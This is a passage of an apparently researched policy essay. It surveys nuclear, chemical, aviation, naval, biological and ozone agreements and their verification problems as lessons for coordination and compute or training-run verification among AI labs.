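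Governments agreed to the treaties quickly, partly because the treaties required little of them. They did not have to limit their reactors or let inspectors into their plants. The duty to give warning does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five main nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which gave the diplomats a starting point. As with the test ban in 1963, a scare pushed governments to accept an idea that experts had already worked out.

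Soviet scientists also gave foreign experts a long and unusually frank account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna that August. But they mostly blamed the operators and played down a flaw in the control rods, which could briefly speed up the reaction during a shutdown. Soviet engineers had noticed this flaw at another plant in 1983. A lab reporting an incident would face a similar temptation to blame the user instead of its own model.

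### How American reactor operators came to inspect each other

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident threatened every nuclear power company. Until then, the companies had mostly ignored each other's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that operators came to feel dependent on each other's safety, since one more accident at the worst-run plant could ruin them all.

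A presidential commission told the nuclear power industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They also hoped to avoid stricter government regulation, according to StoneTurn (2011), a consultancy that reviewed the industry's safety.

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, a team of about 20 inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. INPO then posted the useful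 lessons for the whole industry, without naming the plant.

INPO also graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president took the chief executives of all 26 companies into a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO announced only the plants with the top grade. StoneTurn calls this "management by embarrassment". About four in ten plants got a 1. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

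Besides embarrassment, the companies faced financial pressure. They insured their plants through a mutual insurer they owned together, which could see INPO's grades and charged badly rated plants more. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, or risk losing its cover.

The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, inspected plants itself, and INPO told it about serious problems. From December 1984 INPO inspectors reported widespread failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO. The regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, and the rest of the industry took INPO more seriously after that.

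By 2010 American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and *Changing Business as Usual* reports that a measure of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level. It credits INPO with part of the improvement, but nobody can say how much, because every operator belonged to INPO and regulation became stricter over the same years.

The system also missed some dangerous problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. In one place, only a layer about a quarter of an inch thick still held back the cooling water. The regulator had put the plant in its best category shortly before. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, writes that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspections because of the cost and the pressure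 to restart the reactor.

INPO kept its grades from the public, arguing that plant staff would otherwise be less open with inspectors. In 1985 a group of industry leaders recommended naming the best and worst plants, the only one of their recommendations the industry rejected. INPO fought the campaigner Ralph Nader for nine years to keep the grades secret, and won in 1993. StoneTurn thinks publishing them would have made INPO more powerful. That is plausible, but it might also have made inspections less useful, because plant managers would have had more reason to hide problems that could end up in the newspapers.

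After Chernobyl, reactor operators extended the idea to the rest of the world. In May 1989, before the Cold War was over, Western and Soviet companies met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members share reports of accidents and near misses and send teams to review each other's plants. No world regulator backs WANO, and for many years the reviews were voluntary. WANO did not stop Fukushima's operator from leaving its reactors exposed to a large tsunami, and three of them melted down after one struck in 2011. Members then agreed to more frequent reviews.

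### The chemical industry's promise after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between companies. Jennifer Nash, who studies industry environmental codes, notes that trade associations have acted as regulators only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

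Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. Members had to follow ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company graded its own progress with no required outside check, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

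*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked. It used the pollution reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

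Adding up pounds of pollution would treat a war gas like food colouring, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how small a spill the law requires a company to report. One pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each plant with others like it:

$$RE = E - E^*$$

Here $E$ is the plant's weighted pollution and $E^*$ is the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business that year. A plant with a positive $RE$ pollutes more than similar plants. King and Lenox averaged these scores for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and tracked how the averages changed from year to year.

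Members were dirtier than similar companies outside the programme, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within the same company over time, the difference was too small to be significant, partly because few companies joined or left. Pollution from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members' improvement sped up after 1990 while members kept to about their old pace.

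King and Lenox suspect that some dirty companies joined to look like clean ones, which took away some of the pressure to improve. But members may also have reported their pollution more honestly than other companies, which would make them look worse. The study also provides little evidence about accidents, which had frightened people after Bhopal. It is still better evidence than anyone has for INPO, because it compares members with companies that stayed out.

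*Changing Business as Usual* views Responsible Care more favourably and credits executives with pressing their laggard colleagues to comply. If they did, the effect was too weak to show up in the pollution figures. By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security scheme with outside checks, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the research helped bring about improvements.

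### Airlines that share their near misses

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. Passengers were losing confidence in flying, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, records that two national commissions then called for an 80% cut in the accident rate within ten years. In 1997 the government and industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members include airlines, pilots' unions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing and Airbus, which compete for nearly every large airliner order.

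Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the team's work in AeroSafety World (2007). Joining was voluntary, but each member had to send someone senior enough to commit it to action. Nobody could pass on another member's data without permission. The team began with crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. It went through ten well-documented cases step by step, listed 106 possible remedies and scored them by how many accidents they would probably have prevented. Another group then rejected remedies that were too slow, expensive or impractical. The team repeated this process for landings, loss of control, turbulence and runway collisions.

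By late 2007 the team estimated that its work had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73%. It put the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, which would exceed the target. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations, and some of the fall may be a return to normal after a few unusually bad years.

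Airlines now share reports of problems that never caused a crash. From these reports, they learned that a system for warning pilots when the ground is near gave so many false alarms that some pilots had stopped trusting it. A team worked out the causes, and the number of false alarms dropped. Airlines can usually report honest mistakes without punishment, but the FAA can still stop a company from flying if it breaks the rules on purpose or refuses to fix a problem.

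This cooperation did not end the dangers of competition. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX after Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient rival, and promised airlines that their pilots would need little new training. It then kept important facts about new flight-control software from the FAA officials who set the training requirements. That software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had been on the safety team for two decades by then, but it found it harder to tell a regulator about a flaw that could reduce its sales than to share lessons about old aircraft.

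### What made the difference

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it didn't make Responsible Care work. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and a disaster at one of them would cost each company 100 in lost trust. A safety measure costs a company 3 and lowers its chance of a disaster by one percentage point. On average, the measure saves the industry 10 but saves the company that pays for it only 1. The company therefore won't take the measure, though it will readily sign a code that says everyone should. An insurance discount of more than 2 would make the measure worth taking.

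In the nuclear industry, the insurer and the regulator provided that extra push. King and Lenox cite Rees, who called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Without such a regulator, voluntary schemes have gone badly wrong. In 2004 the US financial regulator let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he closed it in 2008, after Bear Stearns had collapsed. Power companies that had fought off regulation of coal ash wrote a voluntary plan for it instead, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee burst and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

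Reactor operators also had less to lose by helping each other. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies whose customers couldn't switch, and they used a small number of reactor designs. AI labs are more like oil companies, which use varied and fast-changing technology. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the head of the US offshore drilling agency warned that companies might not want inspectors from an INPO-style body to see confidential technology. Airlines share data while competing, but the data is mostly about flying aircraft, which they buy from the same few manufacturers. A lab's safety problems often come from its training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

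Competition law is another obstacle. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or hold back output, and King and Lenox note that it often restricts how far a trade association can punish its members. Oil executives wanted assurances that joint safety work would not expose them to lawsuits. INPO could leave much of the punishment to the insurer and the regulator, and the standards body that AI labs are planning may need a similar arrangement. Labs take fairly little legal risk when they tell each other about a dangerous flaw, but an agreement to delay their next models looks much more like holding back output, unless a government orders or approves it.

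These schemes fit poorly with Sutskever's prediction because all of them, except the locks on nuclear weapons, followed accidents rather than new demonstrations of power. Reactors were no more powerful after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 than before it, but people had seen one fail. A serious accident with an ordinary AI model might therefore do more for cooperation than an impressive new model would, especially if the public blamed the whole industry and not just the lab responsible.

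## Restraint with warships, germ weapons, gene splicing and ozone

Governments capped their battleships in 1922, banned germ weapons in 1972 and agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1974 biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments. All four agreements went further than sharing safety advice, because they limited what rivals could build, make or study. Three largely held, at least for a while, but the Soviet Union broke the ban on germ weapons almost from the start.

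### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building larger battleships. They feared each other's fleets and the cost of building their own. Moderates in Japan accepted limits because an arms race would strain the economy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also saw that a deal would shrink the American fleet. Battleships took years to build and were too big to hide, so each navy could count the ships the others had.

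The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) prints the Washington Naval Treaty, which the five powers signed on 6 February 1922. It set these limits on total tonnage:

| | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
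| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty barred any new battleship from exceeding 35,000 tons or carrying a gun wider than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building one for ten years. It also named the ships the three largest navies had to give up, including 28 American ones, 13 of them unfinished. Each navy had six months to strip out the guns and other fighting equipment, and another year to sink the ships, break them up or turn them into targets. Two of the unfinished American hulls became aircraft carriers instead. In return for its smaller share, Japan got a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new bases across much of the western Pacific.

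The treaty had no inspectors. Each country had to tell the others when it began and finished each ship, and how large and heavy the ship was. Other navies could easily check the number of ships but not their weight, and Italy built several cruisers that were more than 1,000 tons over the limit.

The battleship limits held until the end of 1936, but the competition moved to cruisers. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build, so navies built cruisers up to the permitted size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser numbers. A 1930 treaty signed in London capped cruisers for the three largest navies. It also extended the ban on starting new battleships to the end of 1936, as the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*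 shows.

Many Japanese officers found the London terms humiliating. That November a nationalist shot Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in 1936 that lowered the limit for guns to 14 inches. The text, held by the National Library of New Zealand, let the limit return to 16 inches if any of the 1922 powers had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and later that year began building a battleship with 18-inch guns.

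Japan's government had accepted a limit of 60% of American tonnage in 1922 because it expected to do worse in an open race against a much richer country. Later governments disagreed, which illustrates Jervis's point that leaders can't bind their successors. The treaty offers little support for Sutskever, because hardly anyone at the conference thought battleships might destroy the countries that owned them. The treaty did limit battleships, the weapon admirals valued most in 1922. Aircraft carriers mattered more in the later Pacific war, but the limits on them were so high that for years no navy came close to reaching them.

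### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

Germ weapons frighten their owners as well as their targets, because an epidemic could spread back to the country that started it. Secret American tests in the 1960s found that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. President Nixon ended the American programme to make germ weapons in November 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were slow, unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear bombs. They also worried that poorer countries might use germ weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear bombs, so a worldwide ban suited the United States.

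Few outsiders could see what the secret germ weapons programmes were doing. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a small stock of germs can quickly become a large one.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. Members may not develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins except for peaceful or protective purposes, and they had nine months to destroy any existing weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

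In April 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed this explanation for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second-ranking scientist, confirmed this after moving to the United States in 1992.

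Alibekov later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact stopped, but Soviet officials had no way to check, so American restraint did not reassure them. Scientists had also just learned to splice genes, and Biopreparat used the new methods to make antibiotic-resistant germs. In this case, a more powerful technology made a government more eager to race, even though the weapon could have harmed its own people.

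From 1995, diplomats worked on adding inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and American germ-defence research. The convention now has 189 members and still has no inspectors.

### The biologists who paused their own work

American biologists responded very differently to gene splicing. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and the bacterium was a type that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course. This alarmed another biologist, Robert Pollack, who telephoned Berg, and Berg put off the experiment.

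By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to splice genes. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have given them DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied.

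Nobody had been hurt, and only specialists could judge the danger. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions that grew stricter as the suspected danger rose. The riskiest experiments would still have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their advice into detailed rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment:

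| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory and careful technique |
| P2 | Limited access, and cabinets for work that could send germs into the air |
| P3 | Controlled entry, air that flows inward, and cabinets for all open work |
| P4 | A sealed laboratory with airlocks, sealed cabinets, and showers on the way out |

A second scale measured how weak the bacteria were. At its middle level, no more than one in 100 million could keep the new DNA alive outside the laboratory, and at its top level tests in animals had to confirm this. Researchers who used weaker bacteria could work in a less secure laboratory. Someone splicing monkey genes, for example, could use a P4 laboratory with middle-level bacteria or a P3 laboratory with the weakest kind. Committees at each university oversaw the work, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose NIH funding.

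The fear soon faded. Infection experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium could not easily start an epidemic. In NIH tests, a mouse virus was far less infectious when bacteria carried its DNA. NIH relaxed the rules from 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special precautions. Biologists found it easier to accept limits that further research could loosen.

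The biologists also had little money at stake. In 1974 nobody sold a product made by gene splicing, and Genentech, one of the first companies to try, was founded only in 1976. The biologists competed for prizes and credit, and the pause delayed them all by about seven months. The NIH rules did not bind private companies.

Commercial rivalry tested the rules almost at once. In 1977 a university team in San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a carrier for the DNA that NIH had not yet approved. A Harvard team took its work to a British military laboratory because it needed a P4 room. Genentech and its partners won the race in 1978 by building the human gene from chemicals, a method subject to looser rules. AI labs are long past the stage at which biologists found it easy to pause.

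### The ozone hole and DuPont

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and plastic foam. In 1974 two chemists in California warned that CFCs could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Experts thought that each 1% loss of ozone could increase skin cancer by 5% to 7%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The damage would reach every country, regardless of which ones made the chemicals.

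The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how it went from fighting regulation to demanding it. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious danger, but lobbied against any limits in the meantime. It later said it had expected ozone loss to be slow enough to allow time for research. Americans turned against CFC sprays anyway, and their government soon banned most of them. That left the industry with more factories than it needed, and CFC prices stagnated for more than a decade. DuPont had found possible substitutes but stopped paying for research on them in the early 1980s, because customers would not choose a more expensive chemical and scientists had lowered their estimates of the damage.

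In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted this or yet proved that CFCs were to blame. But people could picture a hole in the sky, which Maxwell and Briscoe call "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one".

DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs in September 1986. Its own scientists had concluded that growing production would seriously damage the ozone layer, and its managers expected that if they did nothing, the United States would pass a strict law that left European competitors free to keep selling. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and only a few large companies could make them. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a secret breakthrough on substitutes.

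Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze the use of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it 20% by mid-1994 and 50% by mid-1999, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported.

The protocol also made staying out costly. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the original trade rules, which required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later imports of many products that contained them. Members also had to discourage sales of CFC technology to non-members. A non-member could escape the import bans by proving that it met the same limits. Suppose a country earns 10 from products made with CFCs, 8 of it from customers abroad, and joining would cost it 3. It does better to stay out while few of its customers have joined, but once they all have, staying out costs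 it 8, more than joining would. Each new member therefore gives the next country more reason to join.

Members report what they make, import and export, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists found that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling too slowly, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Eleven days later an international panel reported that ozone had fallen over the northern hemisphere too, and on 24 March DuPont said it would phase out CFCs completely. The company said only the science had changed its position. Maxwell and Briscoe think the important decision was the commercial one in 1986. Profit probably explains why DuPont could afford to stop, but not why it reversed its position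 within three weeks, when the prospects for profit had barely changed.

The treaty and DuPont's decision set off a race to find substitutes, described at the time in The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* By the end of 1989, DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents on a new family of coolants, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

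The protocol has since halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone over Antarctica will return to its 1980 level by about 2066. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026) still expects recovery this century. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that leaks of chemicals used as industrial ingredients could delay recovery by up to a decade. Some of the first substitutes still harmed ozone, and many warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

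### Does restraint work only when it is cheap?

A sceptic can say that rivals gave up only what they could easily spare. The United States renounced germ weapons that its leaders hardly valued, while the Soviet Union, which did value them, kept its own. The pause in gene splicing delayed biologists by only a few months, and DuPont had a better product to sell in place of ozone-depleting chemicals. Even the battleship treaty, which led its members to sink half-built ships, saved them a great deal of money.

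But the cost of restraint can change, and fear helped lower the cost of giving up CFCs. In the early 1980s the substitutes had no market. CFCs had already become less profitable because consumers were frightened, and the threat of regulation made their future doubtful after the ozone hole was discovered. Once the treaty was signed, chemical companies could count on customers needing substitutes, so they invested in them. Governments signed when the industry still expected to need about five more years to develop substitutes, so they did not simply wait for restraint to become cheap.

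A law that binds every company also costs each one less than switching alone. Suppose a refrigerator sells for $500 and contains $2 of CFCs. A substitute at ten times the price would add $18, less than 4% of the refrigerator's price. A manufacturer that paid this alone might lose customers, but if all manufacturers have to switch, none gains an advantage.

This reply has limits even for ozone. Chemists had identified promising substitutes before the hole appeared, and fear might have led to much less action if they hadn't. Falkner (2005) argues that companies' choices about technology helped shape the ozone rules, so governments did not create the favourable conditions alone. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the same approach would work for climate change, where a few industries would bear most of the cost.

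AI looks more like climate change in this respect, because a cap would restrict the main product of a few very rich companies. The closest equivalent of a CFC substitute would be AI that earns most of the money without the most dangerous abilities. Governments could encourage it by making labs pay for the harm their models cause, or by buying only systems that meet strict safety rules. Such AI might make a cap bearable for the labs, but it would do less to reassure governments. Countries could still keep food cold after giving up CFCs, but they may fear that giving up the most powerful AI would leave them with nothing to match a rival's.

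## Why arms control is rare, and whether limits on AI could be checked

Treaties such as the battleship limits of 1922 and the missile ban of 1987 are famous partly because there are so few. For most of history, countries have armed as they pleased, at great cost. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Two rivals that cut their forces equally could each save much of what they spend without becoming weaker against the other. Political scientists have compared many cases to learn why rivals rarely do this, because no single case can explain it.

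### When inspectors see too much

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, that each side expects the other to cheat, is only part of the reason. They point out that a government could prove it was keeping its word by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. If the inspections needed to catch cheating would reveal too much, no deal is safe for both sides.

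In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is tempted to build a new weapon and the other watches it. In each period, cheating costs $k$ and has a probability $\lambda$ of producing the weapon. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability $\tau$. Leaving out the discounting of future periods, a deal deters cheating when

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\geq\; \lambda G - k$$

Here $S$ is what the deal saves the two sides, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. $G$ is what the cheat would gain from having the weapon. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10%, $k$ is 2, $S$ is 20 and $G$ is 100. The deal then works if inspectors detect at least a third of failed attempts. If $G$ doubles to 200, they have to detect about 89%. If $S$ doubles as well, 39% is enough.

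Growing AI power could raise $G$, because getting ahead looks more valuable to a side that fears its rival. It could also raise $S$ if both sides fear the technology itself, because the savings from a deal then include the harm from a disaster it helps them avoid.

There is also a limit to how much inspection a state can safely accept. Suppose that inspectors able to detect more than 60% of cheating would also learn how their own state could win a war. A deal that needs 39% detection would then be possible, but not one that needs 89%. In this model, if inspectors could learn only whether the other side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

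### From Saddam's palaces to missile factories

Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's examples. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

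Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, also had personal security reasons to keep inspectors out. He lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for protecting him. The CIA was trying to overthrow him. It had placed spies in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to his security.

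In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked such limits, since they had done so in defeated Germany. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried that inspections would teach Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

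Coe and Vaynman also compare pairs of Cold War negotiations. A 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers failed, while the similar SALT talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count launchers. In the first round of talks on medium-range missiles, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. It later realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The second round produced a treaty with narrower inspections and a sensor that revealed little except whether a missile was of the banned type. By then Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

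Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they differ widely in period, weapons and countries, not at random. The arms races they cover account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the inspection problem caused. Other things also changed within each pair, such as Gorbachev coming to power between the two rounds of missile talks. Officials who don't want a deal can use fear of spying as an excuse, which is why the Iraqi recordings are such valuable evidence.

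Other writers put more weight on what rivals want. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its opponents want to overturn the existing order. "Impossible" is too strong, given the missile treaty of 1987. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) sees the Cold War agreements partly as a way for the two superpowers to protect their joint dominance. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains little about a leader like Stalin, who would probably have refused to give up the bomb even if inspections had posed no risk to him.

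### Which weapons are easiest to limit

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask which technologies make the inspection problem worst. If outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, inspectors have to look very closely. If it is also deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces, they will come across many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe rated modern weapons technologies on both scales, compared the ratings with the record of agreements, and found cooperation hardest when a technology had both features.

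Battleships did well on both counts, because they looked nothing like merchant ships and only a few yards could build them. AI does badly on both, because the same chips can run a customer service chatbot or plan a cyberattack, and companies and government agencies often use the same cloud providers. However, these ratings depend on the judgement of researchers who already know which weapons ended up with treaties.

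A cap on all very powerful models would remove the need to tell their uses apart. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles to make limits on mechanised armies easier to check. But everyone would then have lost the benefits of cars and lorries.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control going back centuries in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They found that restraint is more likely when a weapon seems horrible and has limited military value, when the rule is clear, when countries can see whether others are obeying it, and when few countries have to agree. Governments agreed in 1995 not to use lasers designed to blind people, and that ban has largely held. Rules requiring submarines to protect the crews of merchant ships collapsed in both world wars because a submarine that surfaced to give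 warning lost its main advantage.

Only one factor on this list favours limits on AI, which is that few countries can build the most powerful models. AI's military value is high, the rules would be complicated and violations would be hard to see. Many of the bans that held covered only the use of a weapon. The main powers in Europe kept large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War but did not use it on each other's armies, and any gas attack would have been obvious within hours. A secret training run could produce no visible sign, so these successes are weak evidence that a ban on building a model would hold.

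Lists like Scharre and Lamberth's can suggest which factors matter for arms control but can't measure how much each one matters. Countries are often more willing to let others inspect weapons with little military value, so it is hard to separate the effect of low military value from the effect of willingness to allow inspection. The lists also leave out deals that nobody proposed because they looked hopeless.

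### Is AI too different from nuclear weapons?

Many proposals for checking AI borrow from nuclear treaties. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI and collected the objections to doing so. Critics say that AI has uses across the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do most of the research, people disagree about the risks, and AI changes quickly and unpredictably.

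Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful when the two technologies differ, because it helps to know if a nuclear policy would clearly fail for AI. Old plans such as the Acheson-Lilienthal report also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. This defence is fair, but Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so the sample favours people who already found the comparison helpful.

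Several of those works treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium and plutonium because chips, too, are scarce, physical and essential. But a bomb needs a minimum amount of nuclear material, while there is no known minimum number of chips for AI. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips.

### Chips, data centres, training runs and capabilities

The labs' calls for pacing raise the practical question of what inspectors would measure. They have four main options.

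| What to limit | How to check it | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, spot checks | How much computing power each owner has, and where |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, site visits | Where to attack, and what else happens on the site |
| Training runs | Logs, saved copies of the model, partial reruns | Training methods, data and perhaps the model itself |
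| Capabilities | Tests by outsiders | How far ahead unreleased models are, and their weaknesses |

Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so registering new ones at the factory would be fairly easy, but tracing those already sold would be harder. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the world had computing power equal to about 16 million H100s, a common AI chip, at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. An agreement among a few labs would therefore leave out most of the world's AI chips.

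Satellites can spot a large data centre, much as they once counted missile silos, but they can't show what the chips are doing. A list of data centres would also be useful to an enemy. If Katzke and Futerman are right that governments have reason to attack a rival's superintelligence project, governments will not want to reveal where their own projects are.

To check a training run, inspectors could have the lab save copies of its model at regular intervals and keep a record of the data and settings. They could then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training and see whether it turned one saved copy into the next. Yonadav Shavit described such a scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Without protection, the check would expose a lab's most closely guarded secrets. To prevent this, the rerun could take place on sealed computers that report only whether the copies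 match, much as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory reported only the type of missile.

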